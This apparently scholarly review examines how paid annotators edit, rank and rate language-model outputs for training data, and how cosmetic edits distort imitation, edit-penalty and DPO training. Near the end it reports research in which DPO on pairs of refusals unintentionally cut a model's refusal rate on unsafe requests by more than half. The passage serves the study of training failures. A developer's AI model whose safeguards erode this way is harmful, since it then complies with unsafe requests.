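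Even if participants were wrong about how well the edited texts matched their style, they may have been right about quality, which the researchers did not ask any readers to judge. An edited pair records only which version is better, not by how much, and the measurements supported participants' belief that the edited version sounded more like them, on average. If participants were mistaken, they were wrong only in thinking that the edited version fully matched their style.

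Cosmetic changes are also hard to count. Changing "assistance" to "help" or "cozy" to "comfortable", as some participants did, can look pointless, but many of these changes probably reflected real taste, because editing moved the drafts towards each participant's own style more than towards other participants' styles. A developer who trained a general-purpose model on them would teach it the habits of particular people. Participants also said they had corrected facts in about 31% of the drafts, so some of their edits were essential.

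### When people know that an AI wrote the text

People may feel little attachment to AI-written text before they edit it, because they tend to think less of work they believe a machine did. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to rate three slogans encouraging the public to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but the researchers told half of them that AI-powered marketing software had written them and the rest that a marketing professional had. Participants rated how meaningful they found the task before and after, and could suggest their own slogan at the end.

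The AI label lowered how meaningful people found the task by about 0.07 standard deviations. It also lowered the share of people who offered a slogan by 3.4 percentage points from a base of roughly 26%, a relative drop of about 13%. The Dutch participants account for most of this decline. Their rate fell by more than four points, while the American rate fell by less than one, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between the countries could also be due to chance.

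In Abel and Johnson's *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (2025), 654 people read a short story labeled as written by either a human or AI. Those who saw the AI label thought less of the story but were just as willing to pay or work to finish reading it. The work was copying out text, and Nikolova and colleagues note that among those who did it, the AI-label group copied about 19% more words. These people had chosen to continue, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

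If the slogan result carries over to annotation, annotators who know that a model wrote the answer might put less voluntary effort into it. They would then miss more faults, while the quick synonym swap that proves they opened the task would take no more effort than before. But offering a slogan is optional and unpaid, while editing is the annotator's job. In the experiment described earlier, telling translation students that a machine had written their text made no clear difference to how much they changed.

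The label could still distort an annotator's comparison of the two versions. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, had 556 people judge passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* against versions by GPT-4, with no labels, true labels or swapped labels. The labels produced a bias of 13.7 percentage points in favour of supposedly human writing. Annotators know that a machine wrote the original answer and that a person, in this case themselves, improved it. They could therefore prefer the new version without feeling any ownership of it. This bias would presumably also favour versions edited by other people, whereas ownership would favour only the annotator's own edits.

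### Do strangers agree with the editor?

No published study appears to have compared how annotators rate their own edits to training data with how other readers rate the same edits. Without that comparison, nobody can say how often annotators sincerely prefer an edited version that other readers find no better.

The closest evidence comes from an art competition in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles, 2024). Of the 432 participants, 95 only made images with DALL-E 3 (an OpenAI image generator), 168 only scored other people's images from 0 to 10, and 169 did both. The makers of the ten highest-scoring images each won $25.

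Creators scored their own images 1.99 points higher than people who only judged did, a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations. They also scored them 1.74 points higher than judges who had competed did. People who both competed and judged scored their own image 1.57 points higher than other people's images.

Participants also rated how far the person using the generator was an author of the image. On a seven-point scale, creators rated themselves 0.85 points lower than competing judges rated them. People can apparently overrate a piece of work, at least by other people's standards, while hesitating to call it their own. Asking annotators whether an answer feels like theirs would therefore be a poor way to find out whether they overrate it.

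The two-point gap probably exaggerates what would happen with edits. The scores helped to decide who won the money, so creators had a reason to inflate their own. Competing judges scored their rivals no lower than judges with nothing to gain did, but they may still have been generous to themselves. Most creators also made several images and submitted their favourite, so they would like it more than strangers did even if making it had no effect on their judgement. Editors similarly choose wording that suits them.

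More importantly, creators in the competition scored only a finished image. Nobody asked them to compare it with the version before their last change, which would have been the equivalent of the original answer. If they would have scored that earlier version two points too high as well, their preference between the two could still have been accurate.

Writers and readers sometimes agree. In *CoWriter* (2026), people wrote documents with two AI writing systems, one of which guided them through the work in stages. They felt that the documents they wrote with the guided system were truer to their voice and more their own. Independent readers rated those documents at least as high as the others on every question, and most preferred them for fluency and interest. The study tested whether the same system pleases both groups, and they can agree on that more easily than on whether one reworded sentence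 is better than another. Baumler and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Chakrabarty and colleagues in which creative-writing experts preferred AI text edited by other experts over the model's original output.

If strangers comparing answers for training data knew which one a person had edited, the bias that Haverals measured could lead them to choose it too, making the edit look better than it was. Replacing the strangers with language models would not remove the problem, since the 13 models in the same experiment favoured supposedly human writing by 34.3 percentage points.

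## What do paid annotators do when they edit or rank model outputs?

Developers rarely publish the edits they reject, but NVIDIA did with *HelpSteer3*, so outsiders can see what paid editors did before the company corrected them.

### Edits that NVIDIA rejected

NVIDIA had three to five annotators comment on each answer. They had to begin each comment by rating the answer as not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. The company kept the three comments whose ratings agreed most and gave them to a separate group of annotators, who edited the answer. More than 7,000 people in over 80 countries took part through the contractors Scale AI and Translated.

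NVIDIA didn't send editors the answers that most commenters called perfectly helpful, because it thought editing couldn't meaningfully improve them. It also left out answers that most commenters called not helpful, since editors would have had to rewrite them completely. Leaving out the perfect answers removes the case where cosmetic edits are most tempting, because a careful editor would find nothing to fix. It also means this data can't be used to measure how often editors would have changed a perfect answer anyway.

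Each editor had to summarize their changes. NVIDIA used a Llama model to check whether the summary covered the faults described in each comment, and discarded any comment whose faults weren't covered. It also discarded comments that called the answer perfect. On average, 2.3 of the three comments remained, which suggests that in the edits NVIDIA kept, editors ignored at most about 23% of the comments. But the check didn't include the edited answer, so an editor could have passed it by describing a correction without making it.

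Early in the project, editors often ignored the comments and changed what they thought needed changing. NVIDIA calls the results "bad edits" and had the tasks redone. It collected 3,274 answers that had both a bad edit and a later good one, all in response to general or scientific questions in English. That number equals 54% of the answers to such questions in the main set of edits, although the two sets may not cover the same tasks. The table gives the average length of these answers in characters.

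| Questions | Original answer | After the bad edit | After the good edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,747 | 1,649 | 1,789 |
| Science and technology | 1,600 | 1,383 | 1,595 |
| All | 1,717 | 1,595 | 1,749 |

Bad edits shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, or about 7%, while good edits lengthened them by 33. The individual changes varied widely (the standard deviation for bad edits was about 800 characters), so many bad edits probably made the answer longer.

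In one example from the paper, a user typed only "Tourism marriage", and the model replied with a list of points about destination weddings. A commenter objected that the point about "unique experiences" was generic. The good edit removed that point and left the rest of the content unchanged. The bad edit also removed it, but cut a point about the local economy, changed "other regulations" to "other complex regulations", and added a remark about vendors' prices. It also added a final paragraph explaining that many couples marry legally at home and hold a symbolic wedding abroad.

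Inserting "complex" looks like a cosmetic edit. The new paragraph seems more substantial, because someone planning such a wedding might well want the information in it. NVIDIA's label records whether an edit followed the comments, not whether readers preferred the result, so the 3,274 edits labeled bad are not a count of cosmetic edits.

### Avoiding work or showing it?

NVIDIA traces the bad edits to editors who disagreed with the comments. Its researchers inspected some of these disagreements and found that the commenters were right much more often. They suggest that editors had a reason not to notice faults that would take a long time to fix, while commenters lost nothing by pointing them out. They also suggest that the answers got shorter because deleting text is easier than writing it.

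Saving effort explains under-editing at least as well as signalling does. An editor who leaves a serious fault because correcting it would take too long saves the same effort whether or not anyone checks the work. Signalling could explain why the editor then makes an easier change, but the task required an edit and a summary of it, so even an editor with no wish to impress anyone had to change something.

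The commenters and editors were also different people, which weakens any conclusion about their incentives. For general questions, 57% of the commenters were in the United States and 3% in Mexico, compared with 40% and 44% of the editors. The two groups may have differed in training, pay or familiarity with what the users expected. NVIDIA says that Scale AI bases pay on the project, the skills required and local living costs. It doesn't say whether editors were paid by the task or by the hour, which matters because an editor paid by the hour has much less reason to avoid a long correction.

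No human editor returned an answer unchanged. The process gave editors little reason or opportunity to leave an answer alone, so the edits don't show that they feared seeming idle. Other people had already found fault with most of the answers, and NVIDIA sent back work that ignored the comments. An editor who thought the commenters were wrong may have had no way to object except by making a different edit. Some of the bad edits may therefore have been protests, but this is an inference, and NVIDIA reports no interviews with editors.

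When NVIDIA fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these edits, the model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments named clear faults. The researchers think this happened because fine-tuning scores each token separately and human editors keep most of the original tokens. If an editor changes 15 words of a 300-word answer, a model that copies the original still matches the edited version on the other 285.

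NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to stop the editing model from returning answers unchanged. It trained a reward model to prefer each good edit to both the bad edit and the unchanged answer, then trained the editing model to earn high rewards. The 30% therefore reflects a weakness of imitation, not restraint learned from human editors. However, because the unchanged answer lost every comparison that included it, this training provides no examples in which leaving the text alone was the right decision.

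NVIDIA also had in-house annotators compare a model's ordinary answers with answers from the full commenting and editing system, in random order. On the 44 questions with usable answers, they preferred the system's answer on 16 and the ordinary answer on 7, and rated the two about the same on 21. The system wrote several drafts and picked the best result, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of editing. Still, the most common rating was "about the same", which an edited pair can't record.

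### Writers who edit fiction

In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) let editors find the faults for themselves. They hired 18 writers with formal training in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs by three language models, mostly fiction with some travel writing, food writing and essays. The result is the LAMP corpus (Language model Authored, Manually Polished). Writers earned $100 for every 25 paragraphs, which usually took about three hours. They could make as many or as few edits as they liked, with no extra pay for making more.

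The LAMP writers made 8,035 edits, or between seven and eight per paragraph. Of these, 74% were replacements, 18% were deletions and 8% were insertions. HelpSteer3's editors often just deleted text, which is easier than writing something new, as the LAMP writers mostly did. The difference could be due to the LAMP writers' training, the kind of text or their closer contact with the researchers.

Of the 6,468 edits that were not deletions, 70% preserved the meaning according to an automatic measure of similarity. This figure does not show how many edits were cosmetic, partly because the measure is loose. It counted an edit as preserving the meaning when a sentence about a woman who glances down a hallway and notices the quiet became "It was eerily quiet for a Tuesday evening". More importantly, the wording of a story is much of what readers enjoy, so an edit that preserves the meaning can still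 make the story much better.

Several findings suggest that the writers acted on taste. They repeatedly rewrote the same mannerisms, such as phrases built like "a mix of pride and", which they edited in 54% of cases. Writers from the project later compared versions and largely preferred other writers' edited paragraphs to the models' originals. They judged whole paragraphs, though, so a paragraph with five good changes and three pointless ones could still have won easily.

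Some edits also came from professional habit. One writer told the researchers about removing "seem to" before verbs, as in "seemed to amplify", and said the phrase was not technically wrong, only inelegant and "something many writing teachers have told me to avoid". By the writer's own account this was a preferential edit, but the data has no label for those. Writers had to assign every edit to one of seven categories, all of them faults, such as cliché or poor sentence structure. The largest category, awkward word choice and phrasing, held 28% of the edits and probably includes many changes of pure taste.

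The writers made fewer edits to paragraphs they rated higher. After adjusting for how harshly each writer scored, the researchers found an average of 10.2 edits for paragraphs scored 2 out of 10 and 2.4 for those scored 10. Writers who edited only to show some work would have less reason to match the number of edits to the quality of the text. But the writers gave both the "initial" and final scores after they finished editing, so the low initial scores may partly reflect writers marking the original down to justify their changes.

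Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One made 9.4 edits per paragraph, and the others made 6.0 and 6.3. They agreed moderately about which passages needed work, with an average overlap of 0.57, but the overlap fell to 0.23 when a match also required naming the same fault. All three objected to a line about numbers that glared "like an unsolvable riddle". One deleted it, one shortened it to "The numbers stared back", and one wrote a new and longer image. Their shared objection is some evidence that the line was weak, but each of the three revisions would count as the better text in an edited pair.

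### Accepting a suggestion

Annotators can also do too little when a model has done the work first. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 350 crowdworkers (410 in an earlier version of the paper) label excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or a Llama model, sometimes with a note that they came from AI and sometimes already highlighted on the screen.

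The annotators adopted the suggestions so often that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly. The models appeared to perform better when the researchers scored them against the assisted labels than against labels that people had chosen alone. Annotators found the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from AI.

The workers don't seem to have rushed through the task without thinking. In the main experiment, those without suggestions spent 54 seconds on each excerpt, while those with GPT-4's suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds, though they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Schroeder and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the groups failed questions that checked their understanding. People who saw suggestions in the main experiment felt more confident in their answers.

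These annotators chose labels rather than editing text, so applying the result to editing is an inference. An accepted label looks the same whether or not the annotator thought hard about it, but a reviewer may take an unedited model answer as a sign that the editor was idle. If wanting to look busy affects what people submit, they should accept suggested labels more readily than suggested answers of similar quality. The translators described earlier accepted about half of the rewordings that software offered them, but they did a different task, so their acceptance rate can't confirm or rule out this difference.

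### What does effort look like in a ranking?

People who rank or rate answers can't change a word to show that they read them. Researchers usually look for signs that people did not try. *PhyGround* (2026), which collected human ratings of AI-generated videos, removed 107 of its 459 annotators (23.3%) after checking for warning signs such as giving every video the same score, giving identical scores on every question about a video, and differing widely from other raters.

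Such filters could turn varied scores into a way to show effort. If annotators learn that uniform scores lead to rejection, someone who thinks a video deserves the same score on every question has a reason to vary them a little. *PhyGround* reduces this risk somewhat by removing people only when several signs appear together. It is unknown whether annotators do this, but the reasoning is the same as for an editor who worries about returning an answer unchanged.

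An annotator who wants to appear discerning might avoid calling two answers equal. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reports relevant data from 33 graduate students, who judged 720 pairs of answers in two formats at different times. In one format, the students scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers and picked the better one or neither. If they picked one, they also said whether it was a little better or much better.

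When the students compared the answers directly, they expressed no preference 20% of the time. The researchers say this matches the scores given to each answer separately, and their agreement figures imply that students gave both answers the same score in at least 16% of cases. So seeing the answers side by side doesn't seem to have made the students much less willing to call a tie. Paid annotators might behave differently. The students were volunteers on a university course, and their grades didn't depend on how well they agreed with others, so they had little reason to look decisive.

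Agreement between students was similar in the two formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the comparisons. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that there is no evidence that comparisons give better data, although developers often assume they do. Individual students' judgments also differed between formats. In 12% of cases, a student scored one answer higher but chose the other in the direct comparison, and in other cases the student called a tie in only one format.

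Some tasks give annotators a reason to call more ties. Cohere's annotators, for example, don't have to rewrite the better answer if they rate both answers equally or give one of them full marks. An annotator who wants to save effort would do one or the other, just as HelpSteer3's editors may have overlooked faults that took time to fix. This is inferred from the rules, not from observing what Cohere's annotators did.

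Annotators could also exaggerate how much better one answer is, which would matter to a developer who trains on the strength of preferences, as Meta did for Llama 2. If annotators called an answer "much better" only for effect, they should be no more likely to choose it again later than an answer they called "slightly better."

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 73.9% of the cases they had first called "much better" and in 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". The strength ratings were therefore informative, but about a quarter of the strong preferences disappeared or reversed, which suggests that people also overstate how sure they are.

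A similar pattern appears in *PADMÉ* (2026), where three annotators judged each of 150 pairs and said whether they were guessing, leaning or certain. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (on the same scale as kappa), was 0.545 for the 41 pairs where all three annotators were certain, and 0.270 for the rest. Certainty predicted agreement, but annotators who were all certain still often disagreed. Their disagreement could come from real differences in taste as easily as from overstated certainty.

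Many annotation tasks ask for a written reason, and annotators could write a long one to show effort. The comments in *HelpSteer3* provide a rough check on this. NVIDIA asked for 50 to 250 words, and the comments averaged 438 characters, or about 70 words. The average would probably have been further above the minimum if annotators had often used length to impress reviewers. Comments on code were longer, averaging 519 characters, which NVIDIA attributes to code having more concrete problems to point out.

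Even a short comment can be padding. One comment on the wedding answer calls it "mostly helpful", lists what it contains and praises the model for interpreting a vague request. It names no fault, so an editor couldn't tell what kept the answer from being perfect. The commenter may have had a vague reservation, or may have thought "perfectly helpful" would look uncritical. NVIDIA noticed that a model trained on these comments also often described an answer's quality without offering criticism an editor could use.

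### Preferences that people do not have

Annotators who have no opinion may also report a preference because the task requires one. Survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that non-attitudes are common in training data and that developers mistake them for human values. They looked for people who gave different ratings to the same or very similar material.

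In the PRISM dataset, researchers found 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classed 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. A greeting gives people almost nothing to judge, but they still have to choose a number. Like a cosmetic edit, such a rating meets the demands of the task but gives the developer no information about which answers are better. The 57% covers only the inconsistent cases, so it can't be used to estimate the share of all ratings that are meaningless.

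In *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset, people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, and for 18.6% of the requests, this reversed the majority verdict on whether the request was harmful. The more consistent half of the annotators had given harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, so the inconsistent ratings made requests look less harmful rather than cancelling out.

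The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, although the abstract describes them as the change that filtering causes. Removing one half would move the overall average by only about half that much. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close votes. A person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and high ratings.

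The researchers think carelessness does not fully explain why some annotators were inconsistent, because the inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and content of the request. Demographic and psychological traits did not predict who would be inconsistent. But *PluriHarms* itself reports that education and experience of toxic material help explain why annotators disagree about harm. Developers who remove inconsistent annotators may therefore lose some real differences of opinion as well as noise.

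Estimates of an annotator's reliability can mislead when they are based on too few labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) reports an average estimated reliability of 0.646 in the MultiPref preference dataset, with most annotators between 0.5 and 0.8. The lowest scores belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few examples. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or discounting inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

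### Does choosing an answer make people like it more?

Even a person who starts with no preference may form one by choosing. Jack Brehm tested this in 1956 by asking women to rate household products, letting them choose one of two to keep, and then asking them to rate the products again. They rated the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower, especially when their first ratings of the two had been close. According to dissonance theory, people do this to feel better about giving up the good points of the option they rejected.

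In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the ratings could move apart even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose an annotator consistently thinks one answer deserves 6 out of 10 and another deserves 4, but carelessly gives both a 5. Asked to choose, the annotator will probably pick the answer worth 6, and when rating them again will likely give scores closer to 6 and 4. The new ratings differ because the annotator already preferred one answer and the first ratings missed it, not because the annotator made a choice.

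Chen and Risen had some people rate the items twice before choosing. Their ratings also moved apart in the direction of the choice they later made. A fair test has to compare this movement with the movement when people choose after the first rating and before the second. A 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined experiments designed to avoid this problem and still found that choosing changes preferences.

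None of these experiments involved training data, so their relevance to annotators is an inference. Meta's annotators for Llama 3 chose the better of two answers before anyone edited it. If choosing made them fonder of that answer, they might have overlooked some of its faults, which would lead to too little editing. An annotator who picks an answer and then rates how much better it is could also overstate the difference.

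Chen and Risen's objection also applies to studies of editing. Suppose annotators rate an answer, decide whether to edit it, and later rate the original again. Those who chose to edit will tend to rate the original lower the second time, even if editing didn't change their opinion, because they liked the answer less than their first rating suggested. A researcher who ignored this would mistake the drop for an effect of editing.

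## What does a cosmetic edit teach a model in principle?

In an earlier example, an annotator changed "needs more time" to "requires additional time" and overlooked the false statement that water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains. A developer can train a model to imitate the edited sentence, penalize the model for the size of the edit, or record that the edited sentence was preferred to the original. The two changed words affect the model differently in each case.

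### One small edit, three kinds of training

If the model is trained to imitate the edited sentence, only two of the 18 tokens came from the annotator, counting each word and punctuation mark as one token. The model wrote the other 16 and would often write them again, so training on them changes little. One of those 16 is the false word "higher", which this training makes slightly more probable.

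An edit-distance penalty counts two changes against the model. But an annotator who swaps words for show would have done so whatever the model had written, so every phrasing incurs about the same penalty on average. Such edits add noise to the penalty because they fall on answers at random. They also set a minimum penalty that better writing can't reduce. Gao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the penalty may never reach zero, partly because users may make edits "inconsistent with their preference".

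Preference training works on the difference between the two sentences. For each token, let *a* be how much its log-probability has risen since training began:

$$a_t(y) = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the gap between the scores of winner *w* and loser *l* in DPO as a sum of these terms:

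$$s(w) - s(l) = \beta\Big[\sum_t a_t(w) - \sum_t a_t(l)\Big]$$

The original and edited sentences are identical up to "pasta", the twelfth token. Each of those twelve tokens follows exactly the same words in both sentences, so the model gives it the same probability in both, and its two terms cancel:

$$s(w) - s(l) = \beta\Big[\sum_{t=13}^{18} a_t(w) - \sum_{t=13}^{18} a_t(l)\Big]$$

The cancellation is exact at every step of training. It removes "higher" from the calculation, so this pair neither rewards nor penalizes the mistake. The terms for the two changed words remain, as do those for "time to cook" and the full stop. Those last four tokens are the same in both sentences, but they follow different words, so their probabilities can differ and their terms may not cancel.

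DPO therefore concentrates its training signal on a few words. For DPO's formula to give the edited sentence a 95% chance of being preferred to the original, with β at 0.1, the odds of the edited sentence relative to the original would have to rise about six-trillion-fold (19 to the power of 10). With two unrelated 300-word answers, that change could be spread over hundreds of tokens, but here it has to come from six positions. A developer would normally stop training long before that point, but the smaller change would still be concentrated in the same few words.

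### How often does each version win?

Misra and colleagues worked out what edited pairs reveal about preferences. Let *p*(*y*) be the rate at which the model writes answer *y*, and *q*(*y′* | *y*) the probability that an editor who receives *y* turns it into *y′*. A pair containing these two answers can arise in two ways. The model may write *y* and the editor change it to *y′*, in which case *y′* wins. Or the model may write *y′* and the editor change it to *y*, in which case *y* wins. Among all pairs of these two answers, *y′* therefore wins with probability

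$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{p(y)\,q(y' \mid y)}{p(y)\,q(y' \mid y) + p(y')\,q(y \mid y')}$$

This formula only counts pairs, so it holds whatever the editor's motive. To learn anything about quality from it, a developer needs an assumption about how people edit. Misra and colleagues use a balance condition:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid y)}{q(y \mid y')} = \frac{\pi_*(y')}{\pi_*(y)}$$

Here π<sub>*</sub> is the ideal model, which keeps the expected cost of editing low while staying fairly close to the original model. If the ideal model would write *y′* three times as often as *y*, an editor must be three times as likely to change *y* into *y′* as to change *y′* into *y*. Editing would therefore leave the ideal model's overall distribution of outputs the same, because changes in opposite directions would balance.

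Substituting the condition into the formula gives

$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{p(y)\,\pi_*(y')}{p(y)\,\pi_*(y') + p(y')\,\pi_*(y)}$$

So *y′* wins more than half the time if the current model produces it too rarely relative to *y*, even if the ideal model would still produce *y* more often. DPO can allow for this because it compares each answer's probability with its probability under the reference copy.

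Misra and colleagues use this result to justify training with DPO on edited pairs. Their definition of the ideal model uses a parameter, β, to control how far it may stray from the original, but the last line of their derivation leaves out a division by β. With the division restored, DPO's best solution matches the ideal model when DPO's own strength parameter is 1. Smaller values move the model further from the original than the ideal model is. The researchers tried 0.1 and 0.5.

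Those experiments used simulated users who edited for a reason. A Qwen model revised summaries and emails written by a smaller Llama model to suit preferences hidden from the smaller model, such as a liking for bullet points. A thorough simulated user applied every relevant preference, and another applied only some of them each time. The researchers trained the Llama model on these edits and then had the thorough user edit 200 new texts. The table gives the average number of word changes per word of the model's text, so lower is better.

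| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

For summaries, imitation helped much more after thorough edits than after partial ones. The researchers' theory predicts this, because a model that copies half-improved texts learns to write half-improved texts. DPO did equally well with both kinds of email edits, but with thorough summary edits it did worse than no training. Models trained with DPO, alone or combined with imitation, also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetitions. The simulated users had no reason to make cosmetic edits, so the results don't test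 the effect of such edits.

Misra and colleagues had in mind people who edit a text because they need to use it. They contrast these users with hired annotators, whose work usually needs a quality check. An annotator who edits for show can easily violate the balance condition.

### A preference that nobody has

As a hypothetical calculation, suppose a model has to begin a sentence with either "However" or "But". In 1,000 answers it uses "However" 900 times and "But" 100 times. Neither readers nor editors care which word it uses, but the editors replace each word with the other 20% of the time to show that they have done some work.

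The editors change "However" to "But" in 180 answers and "But" to "However" in 20, so "But" is the preferred version in 180 of the 200 resulting pairs. The developer sees a 90% preference for "But", though no reader or editor has that preference.

The editors treated the two words alike, but they had nine times as many chances to remove "However" as "But". When the swap rates are equal, they cancel out of the formula, and the word that the model uses less is always preferred in more of the pairs. Collecting more answers would not average out these pointless edits, and the preference for "But" would remain at 90%. The preference would also be 90% if editors made swaps only 2% of the time, because the data would then contain 18 pairs favouring "But" and 2 favouring "However".

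At DPO's best solution, the model's implied preferences match those in the data. The ratio of "But" to "However" is then

$$\frac{\pi(\text{But})}{\pi(\text{However})} = \frac{1}{9} \times 9^{1/\beta} = 9^{\,1/\beta - 1}$$

The 1/9 is the ratio before training, and the other factor comes from the nine-to-one result in the pairs. The table compares this solution with other uses of the same edits.

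| Training | Share of answers with "But" |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Edit-distance penalty | 10% |
| Imitation of all 1,000 final answers | 26% |
| Imitation of only the 200 edited answers | 90% |
| DPO, strength 1 | 50% |
| DPO, strength 0.5 | 90% |
| DPO, strength 0.1 | more than 99.9999% |

At strength 0.1, "However" appears in about one answer in 390 million. A separate reward model would learn the same false preference, scoring "But" about 2.2 points higher than "However". Training the language model to maximize those scores, with a penalty of the same strength for drifting from the original model, would lead to the same solution as DPO.

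The edit-distance penalty doesn't change the choice between the words because each word leads to an average of 0.2 changes per answer. In a real sample, chance would make one word appear to need slightly fewer changes than the other.

Imitation changes the model only modestly if the developer includes the 800 answers that nobody edited. Those answers yield no pairs for DPO, and pairing each one with itself would have no effect on training because the two scores would always be equal. DPO therefore makes no use of the fact that editors left each word alone 80% of the time. A developer who discards the untouched answers before imitation loses the same information, and the model ends up writing "But" 90% of the time.

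The example also does not fit the framework of Misra and colleagues. Equal swap rates satisfy the balance condition only if the ideal model uses the two words equally often. But both words have the same edit cost, so the model that keeps edit costs low while staying close to the original is the original itself, which uses "However" 90% of the time. The two descriptions of the ideal model conflict because these edits were not made to fix a fault.

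Editors with a real preference could produce the same 200 pairs. If they thought the model overused "However" and wanted an even mix of the two words, strength 1 would give them that. A developer can't tell from the pairs alone which kind of editor made them.

The calculation assumes that each word is a single token, that the choice affects nothing else in the answer, and that editors make no other changes. It also assumes that the sample has no random error and that training continues until the loss can fall no further. In practice, training stops earlier, and other examples containing the same words may pull the model in other directions. If the developer added 200 ordinary comparisons in which readers split evenly between the two words, the overall preference for "But" would fall to 70%. At strength 0.1, the model would still use "However" in only about one answer in 530.

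### When both answers become less likely

In the "However" example, one word gains whatever probability the other loses. In longer answers, DPO can make both the winner and the loser less probable, because its loss depends only on the gap between their scores. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the winner's probability "likelihood displacement". Pal and colleagues had noticed it earlier in 2024, in datasets where the two answers differed by only a few edits.

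Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain the fall in terms of gradients. An answer's gradient is the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to make that answer more probable. If the winner's gradient is *g<sub>w</sub>* and the loser's is *g<sub>l</sub>*, one small step of DPO changes their log-probabilities by approximately

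$$\Delta \log \pi(w) \approx C\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(l) \approx C\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

where *C* is a positive number. When two answers are alike, their gradients point in similar directions, so pushing the model away from the loser also pushes it away from the winner. Suppose the squared lengths are 4 for the winner and 9 for the loser, and the product of the two gradients is 5. The winner's log-probability then falls by *C* and the loser's by 4*C*. The gap has grown by 3*C*, so the loss improves although the model has become less likely to write either answer.

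Yuan and colleagues calculate how DPO changes the probability of each word in the winning answer when an edit replaces a single word. Words before the edit are unaffected because their contributions from the two answers cancel. The new word becomes more probable. The shared words after it become less probable, because DPO pushes them down in the loser, where they appear in almost the same context. This result comes from a simplified model and assumes that the shared words were at least as probable after the winner's word as after the loser's. It predicts a larger fall when more text follows the edit, so swapping a synonym near the start of a long answer could do more damage than swapping one near the end.

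The researchers tested this by training GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, to label the mood of tweets. When the winner and loser were just "Positive" and "Negative", the winner's probability rose. It fell when both continued with "sentiment", and fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". However, the measured gradients did not meet the formula's condition for a fall, which the researchers attribute to the formula being only an approximation. The experiment therefore supports the prediction about longer endings better than it supports the formula.

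Razin and colleagues found that displacement can occur even when each answer is a single word. They trained models on one prompt at a time, each asking whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" became more probable. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that became more probable included "No" and "Never".

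Their explanation is that a model represents each word as a list of numbers, and training moves the model's internal state in the direction of the winning word's numbers minus the losing word's. If the two words mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction removes most of what they share. The remainder may have little to do with either meaning, and any word whose numbers lie in that direction becomes more likely. This makes pairs of synonyms riskier than they look, at least when the model learns from one pair at a time.

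Something similar happened when Razin and colleagues used full-length answers to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. The model had written both answers in each training pair. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so a reward model picked the winner. After DPO, the model refused only 33.4% of the unsafe requests in the training data, down from 74.4%. Picking the winner at random when both answers were refusals gave similar results. The choice of winner is also arbitrary in an edited pair whose two versions are equally good, although the refusals in this study were separate answers, not light edits of each other.

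Light edits do not necessarily do this kind of harm. In a large preference dataset, Razin and colleagues found that a score based on the model's internal representations of the two answers in each pair predicted displacement, while edit distance did not. But different models had written the answers in that dataset, so even its most similar pairs may have differed more than an answer and its edited version. In the highest-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the preferred one, which suggests that deleting needless words may carry more risk than adding them.

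Displacement may also be harmless. If "needs more" and "requires additional" both become less probable and "takes longer" replaces them, readers lose nothing. Razin and colleagues point to DPO's success in general instruction following as a sign that displacement is often benign.

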